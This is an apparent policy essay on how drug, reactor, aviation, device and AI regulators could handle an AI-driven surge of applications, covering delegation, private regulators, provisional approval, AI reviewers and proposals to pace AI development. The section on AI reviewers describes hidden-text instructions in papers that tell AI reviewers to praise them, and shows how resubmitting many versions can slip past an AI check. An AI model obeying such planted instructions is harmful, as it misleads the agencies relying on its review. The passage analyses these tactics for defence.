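Fusion shows how an entirely new energy technology might fare. A fusion plant would join light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones as today's nuclear plants do, and no company has yet sold electricity from fusion. If AI solved the remaining engineering problems, dozens of companies might want to build fusion plants within a few years.

In 2023 the NRC's commissioners decided to regulate fusion machines under the rules for radioactive materials, which also cover some particle accelerators, instead of the rules for reactors. Congress supported that approach in the ADVANCE Act. The approach is reasonable because a fusion reaction stops within moments if anything goes wrong, and the machine has no fuel that could melt down as the core at Three Mile Island did. The main hazards are tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and metal parts that become radioactive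 during use.

For developers, the largest practical difference is who issues the licence. About 40 states regulate radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC, so a state office could license a fusion plant without the mandatory hearing that a reactor needs. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to build a plant in Virginia, one of these states. Many agencies would then share the work from a surge of fusion plants, and one slow office couldn't delay the whole country. But state radiation offices are used to hospital equipment and industrial gauges. Few would have anyone who had examined a fusion machine, and several might try to hire the same experts.

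The decision also came before the first application, so fusion companies can design their machines around the planned rules. Advanced reactor companies, by contrast, spent years working with rules written for water-cooled plants. But regulators chose the category before anyone had run a commercial fusion machine, so it may not fit the machines that companies eventually build. The commissioners allowed for this by telling their staff to report back if a future design looked much more hazardous than those they had considered.

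A fusion plant with a lighter licence would still have to wait in the grid queue. Its owner would have to request a connection years in advance, while still unsure when the machine would work, and might have to pay a penalty for withdrawing. Solar developers can predict their opening dates much better. The readiness tests that remove speculative solar farms from the queue could therefore also make it harder for the first fusion plants to get a place.

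## Proposals to raise regulatory capacity or slow the surge

An agency that can't hire reviewers fast enough can delegate some of the checking to manufacturers or private certifiers. American aviation officials let aircraft makers certify much of their own work, and European governments rely on private certifiers to approve medical devices. Both arrangements have saved governments a great deal of work but have also let dangerous products through.

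### Aircraft makers that certify their own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The agency delegates part of this work to manufacturers. At Boeing, for example, employees paid by the company check drawings, calculations and test results on the FAA's behalf. FAA engineers supervise them and are supposed to concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous.

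Delegation helps with a backlog because a company that designs more aircraft can also assign more people to check them. Its engineers usually know the design better than any official. Even after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a panel of outside experts called the system effective and advised against dismantling it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

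The Boeing 737 MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on two flights less than five months apart. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019.

An agency that delegates routine work relies on others to identify which work is routine. House investigators, quoted by Good Morning America, found that Boeing had failed to class its MCAS software as safety-critical. This made MCAS look less like a new system and helped Boeing avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the changes, since airlines wanted their 737 pilots to switch to the MAX with little retraining.

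The final House report blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". If he was right, extra reviewers who only checked the MAX against the existing rules would also have approved it.

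Congress tightened the system in 2020 and ordered another expert review. The reviewers made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

Delegating review is safest for familiar products, which an agency could probably review quickly anyway. A surge of invention would bring many new kinds of products, and officials would have to understand each one well enough to know which parts of the review to keep for themselves.

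### Europe's private device certifiers

A company that wants to sell a hip implant in the European Union applies to a certifier known as a notified body. National governments authorise these bodies, most of which are private. The company chooses one and pays it, and a certificate from any of them is valid throughout the EU.

Because companies can choose their certifier, certifiers have a reason to be lenient. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a badly flawed hip implant and found certifiers willing to help them get it approved. By then a French company, PIP, had spent years filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its German certifier had inspected the company's procedures and paperwork but had not tested the implants.

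The EU responded with stricter rules, which took effect in May 2021. Companies needed more clinical evidence, including for devices already on sale, and every certifier had to apply for authorisation again. Some certifiers dropped out, so capacity fell just as the work increased.

By October 2022, companies had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates. The European Commission expected the number of certificates to reach about 7,000 by May 2024, when nearly 23,000 old certificates would have expired. Hospitals could have lost devices they had used safely for years. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and 2028 for the rest.

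The EU created this surge itself by ordering a re-examination of old products, as Congress did with drugs in 1962. The certifiers could charge for every application and set their staff's salaries, but they couldn't expand fast enough. They needed the same scarce experts as a government agency would, and new certifiers had to wait for officials to authorise them.

### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, think governments could get more from private regulators by measuring their results. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026) develops a scheme they first proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

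For self-driving cars, for example, a government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators that could show their methods would achieve it. Each carmaker would have to hire one of them but could choose which one and switch later. That regulator would write the detailed requirements. It might also demand the cars' driving data and use AI to look for risky behaviour.

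The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. To discourage them from competing by being lenient, the government would audit the results and could revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients had too many accidents.

Private regulators could reduce a backlog because they could raise money from investors and pay engineers more than a government can. Officials might then supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Private regulators could also fix a rule mismatch. If the law sets a maximum accident rate but does not specify the tests, a private regulator can design a new test for a new kind of car without waiting for the law to change.

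Hadfield and Clark recognise that a private regulator might help its customers cheat. They point to credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis were shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government supervision. They also point to the FAA's oversight of Boeing, which was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the 737 MAX crashes. Their scheme therefore still needs a government with enough money, expertise and political will to revoke licences.

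It also needs outcomes that officials can measure fairly quickly. Suppose two private regulators each approve 200 products a year, and an average of two of the careful regulator's products turn out to be seriously harmful, compared with four of the careless one's. By chance, the careful regulator would have four or more harmful products in about one year in seven, and the careless one would have two or fewer in about one year in four. It could take the government many years to tell them apart, especially if the harm was slow to appear.

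The problem is worse for disasters that must not happen even once. One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is stopping terrorists from using AI models to make biological weapons. Governments can't wait for attacks to happen and then count them, so an expert group would judge whether a testing company's methods justified "high confidence". That seems sensible, but the government would then be reviewing the regulators' methods much as it now reviews products, with the same need for experts.

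### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers have begun to borrow from this scheme for AI systems rather than drugs or reactors. The table compares the original scheme with a California law and a bill in Congress.

| | Hadfield and Clark's scheme | California's SB 813, as enacted | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use a private regulator | Every company the government chooses to regulate | Nobody | The largest AI developers |
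| What the government sets | The outcome to achieve | Criteria for approving auditors | A duty to reduce catastrophic risks adequately |
| Penalty for a bad regulator | Loss of licence | Loss of official designation | Loss of licence |

California's bill got weaker as it advanced. The 2025 version offered companies some protection from lawsuits if they volunteered for certification, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 is still voluntary but no longer offers that protection. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is only relevant evidence in court and doesn't settle the case.

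Companies may pay the auditors who assess them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A lenient auditor could still win more repeat business. The state has until January 2028 to write its criteria, almost three years after a senator introduced the bill.

A companion law requires California to set up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry group opposed them because it feared that California's rules would clash with national and international standards.

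The FRONTIER Act is closer to the original scheme because it would require the largest developers to be assessed by licensed private verifiers. According to PolicyRisk, the threshold for a very large firm is $5 billion in revenue. Only a handful of AI developers are that big, and Hadfield and Clark warn that a market with two or three customers can't support competing regulators. The bill would require the GAO to monitor whether there are enough verifiers. Its sponsors have since revised it, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

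Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom, a group that campaigns for these laws. Licensed AI verifiers have no track record yet, so the best evidence comes from older forms of delegation, and that evidence is mixed.

### Relying on other countries' approvals

A drug regulator can also save work by using another country's review. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines agency has had a fast route for drugs already approved in the United States, the EU, Japan or a few other places. The agency aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 in others, and it can still refuse approval.

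Small countries gain the most from relying on foreign regulators' decisions. The United States would gain less, because companies usually apply there early. In 2025 the FDA's drug centre could have relied on a foreign decision for only about 30% of its new drugs, because no other country had yet approved the rest. That share would rise if AI-designed drugs started to reach patients in China first, but American officials would then have to decide how far to trust the Chinese regulator.

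Thalidomide shows the risk of relying on other countries to vet drugs. It was on sale in West Germany from 1957 and in Britain from 1958. If the FDA had relied on either country in 1960, Americans would have been able to buy it too.

Companies might also seek approval in the country with the laxest regulator. Suppose that five regulators each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful drug, and that their mistakes are independent. If one approval opened all five markets, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Requiring approvals from two countries would cut the chance of the drug getting through to about 2%. In practice, the regulators would read mostly the same trial data and often make the same mistake, which would reduce both the company's gain from shopping around and the protection a second approval gives patients.

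A country could also lower its standards to attract applicants and their fees. Europe's device certifiers had this incentive, because a certificate from any of them allowed a device to be sold across the EU. Relying only on a short list of trusted regulators would help, as would reading the foreign reviewers' reports instead of copying their decisions.

Agreeing on common rules first would be safer but very slow. Hadfield and Clark point out that an international effort to harmonise medical device regulation began in 1992 and failed after 20 years.

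However the countries arrange it, some regulator still has to do the first review. If ten countries relied on the FDA and it received ten times as many applications, all ten would have to wait for its reviews.

### Approving first and checking later

Provisional approval lets a company sell a product with less evidence but requires it to provide the rest later. The FDA's accelerated approval works this way, and companies have often been slow to finish the follow-up trials. One possible remedy is an approval that expires unless the company proves that the product works.

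Japan adopted this approach in 2014 for treatments made from living cells. A company can win approval for up to seven years by showing that its treatment is safe and probably works. In 2015 the government approved HeartSheet, a patch of muscle cells for failing hearts, after a trial with seven patients. It allowed five years for the follow-up and later extended this to eight. In 2024 expert advisers concluded that the evidence still didn't show that HeartSheet worked.

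An expiry date is still better than an open-ended promise because it puts the burden on the company to act. Without one, the FDA has to go through a legal process to remove a drug. But officials can postpone an expiry date, and they will feel pressure to do so when patients believe the treatment is helping them.

In a surge, unfinished studies would accumulate even if every study met its deadline. An agency that gave 100 provisional approvals a year, each requiring a four-year study, would have 400 studies to supervise at any time. If studies finished three years late on average, that number would rise to 700. The backlog would have moved from before the drugs went on sale to after, when patients were already taking them.

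Lawsuits could make companies more careful while they wait for the results, but only if the companies can pay damages. Suppose a start-up with $20 million sells a drug that injures 1,000 people, and a court awards each person $500,000. The company would owe $500 million and could pay only 4% of it. A government could require insurance as a condition of provisional approval. The insurer would have a financial reason to check the product, although it would have little data for setting the premium.

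Some victims could never win a case. If a drug raised the yearly risk of a heart attack from 2% to 3%, a third of the heart attacks among its users would be due to the drug, but no patient could easily prove that the drug caused theirs. Only a comparison of many patients would reveal the harm, so lawsuits can't replace monitoring.

Provisional approval makes the most sense when harm shows up quickly and people can easily stop using the product. A doctor can stop prescribing a pill within days of a warning, but removing a hip implant requires another operation, and nobody can yet reliably undo an edit to a patient's genes.

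### AI reviewers

If AI speeds up invention, it could presumably speed up review too. So far, the FDA's Elsa and the tools at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mainly help staff find, summarise and compare documents. Such tools would have to take over most of the review work to keep up with a tenfold surge.

If AI does a share *p* of the work on each application, the same staff can handle 1/(1 − *p*) times as many. A tenfold increase requires AI to do 90% of the work, which leaves reviewers six minutes for each hour they used to spend. The agency would then be relying on the AI's judgement, even if an official still signed every decision.

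The agency would have to keep testing its AI, both on old applications with known errors and on a random sample of new ones that human teams review separately. This would take up experienced reviewers' time, but much less than reviewing every file would.

Applicants will also adapt to AI review. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found research papers containing instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, hidden in white or tiny text. An agency can screen for crude tricks like these, but it is harder to stop a company from revising its application until the AI approves it. Suppose an AI reviewer catches a serious flaw nine times out of ten. If a company can privately test 20 differently worded versions, and each is an independent try, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.9²⁰). The AI reviewer would also be a poor check on an application written with the same model, because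 it might repeat the model's mistakes.

An agency could sensibly publish an AI tool that lets companies check that their applications are complete, while keeping its AI safety review system private. The public tool could save a lot of work, since incomplete applications have slowed both drug and reactor reviews. The agency would also limit resubmissions and ask for the raw trial data, which a company can't improve by rewording.

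AI reviewers would help most with backlogs, and the agency could use some of the saved time to make reviews more thorough. They would help less with disputes about values, such as the one over how much risk of a reactor catastrophe was acceptable.

### Preparing before the surge

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that governments should leave some problems to future AI and start on others now. Paying people to search by hand for drug candidates makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster. But negotiating a new institution or training an expert takes years, and better AI might not shorten that by much.

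They would start by removing obstacles to AI in government, such as slow procurement and unresolved worries about data privacy. Officials also need systems secure enough for sensitive work, and time to learn when to trust them. In a very fast surge, getting useful AI even a few months sooner could matter a great deal.

At a conference in October 2025, Dean Ball guessed that just under 10% of American government workers used AI, while a Gallup survey put the figure for all workers at 40%, according to Big Think. Another speaker said the White House ran a single small AI model in a supply closet. Government workers probably did use AI less than workers overall, though Ball's figure was a guess and several agencies have since adopted AI tools.

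Samuel Hammond, an economist at the same conference, suggested bypassing regulators instead of waiting for them to reform. He pointed to Uber, which made city taxi commissions irrelevant in many places when they failed to adopt ride-hailing apps. Bypass worked fairly well for taxis because passengers can judge a ride by the end of it, which patients can't do with a cancer drug. Big Think's writer also concluded that governments would have to do much of the slow work of reform.

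The Covid-19 pandemic gives some support for preparing early. The FDA already had its emergency authorisation power, so it didn't have to wait for a new law. But agencies can prepare for a surge that never comes, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it expanded after 2005 for an expected reactor boom.

The best preparations are therefore those that cost little if the surge never comes. An agency could organise its old files now so that it can test AI reviewers on them, and get legal authority to hire quickly. It could also keep retired reviewers on call. Suppose it paid 200 of them $10,000 each a year to stay up to date and return if needed. That would cost $2 million a year, compared with $40 million for 200 full-time reviewers at $200,000 each.

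### Slowing the surge at its source

All these proposals try to help regulators keep up. Another option is to slow the AI progress that would cause the surge. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

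In November, Dario Amodei gave a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing, and accept evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

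The wait would matter more as AI progress sped up. If a company produced a much stronger model every 180 days, a 75-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 42%. If AI had cut the cycle to 60 days, the same wait could more than double it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a limit would be hard to enforce with today's measurements. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up varied widely with the method, so a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether the company had broken the limit.

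These proposals are mainly about keeping AI itself safe, but they would also give other regulators time. Suppose that AI leads to 1,000 drug applications, and that the FDA can review 60 in the first year and ten more each year after that.

| End of year | Backlog if 200 arrive each year for 5 years | Backlog if 100 arrive each year for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 40 |
| 2 | 270 | 70 |
| 3 | 390 | 90 |
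| 4 | 500 | 100 |
| 5 | 600 | 100 |

In the slower case, the backlog then shrinks and disappears by the end of the ninth year, but only because the agency keeps expanding. If its capacity stayed at 60, the backlog in this case would be 400 after ten years.

Slowing new models would also not restrict the ones companies already have. Drug developers could keep using those to find new molecules, and AI developers abroad could keep improving theirs unless their governments slowed them too.

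David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The worry is that a leading company would help write rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Some safety advocates also suspect Anthropic of self-interest, but because they see its proposals as too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill from the company as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and argued that the draft could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

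Both criticisms are reasons to read any bill closely, particularly for who has to comply and who can grant exemptions, but neither shows that slowing down is a mistake. The capture explanation also fits the employees' letter less well, since many signers probably own shares in companies that would grow more slowly.

The more serious objection is that delay would lead to more deaths. If AI would eventually cure a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, getting the cure 75 days later would mean about 20,000 more deaths. But if the FDA already had a long backlog, the drug would have spent those 75 days waiting for a reviewer anyway, so slower discovery might not delay its approval. Slowing AI would therefore harm patients less when regulators are already overwhelmed than when they could have kept up.
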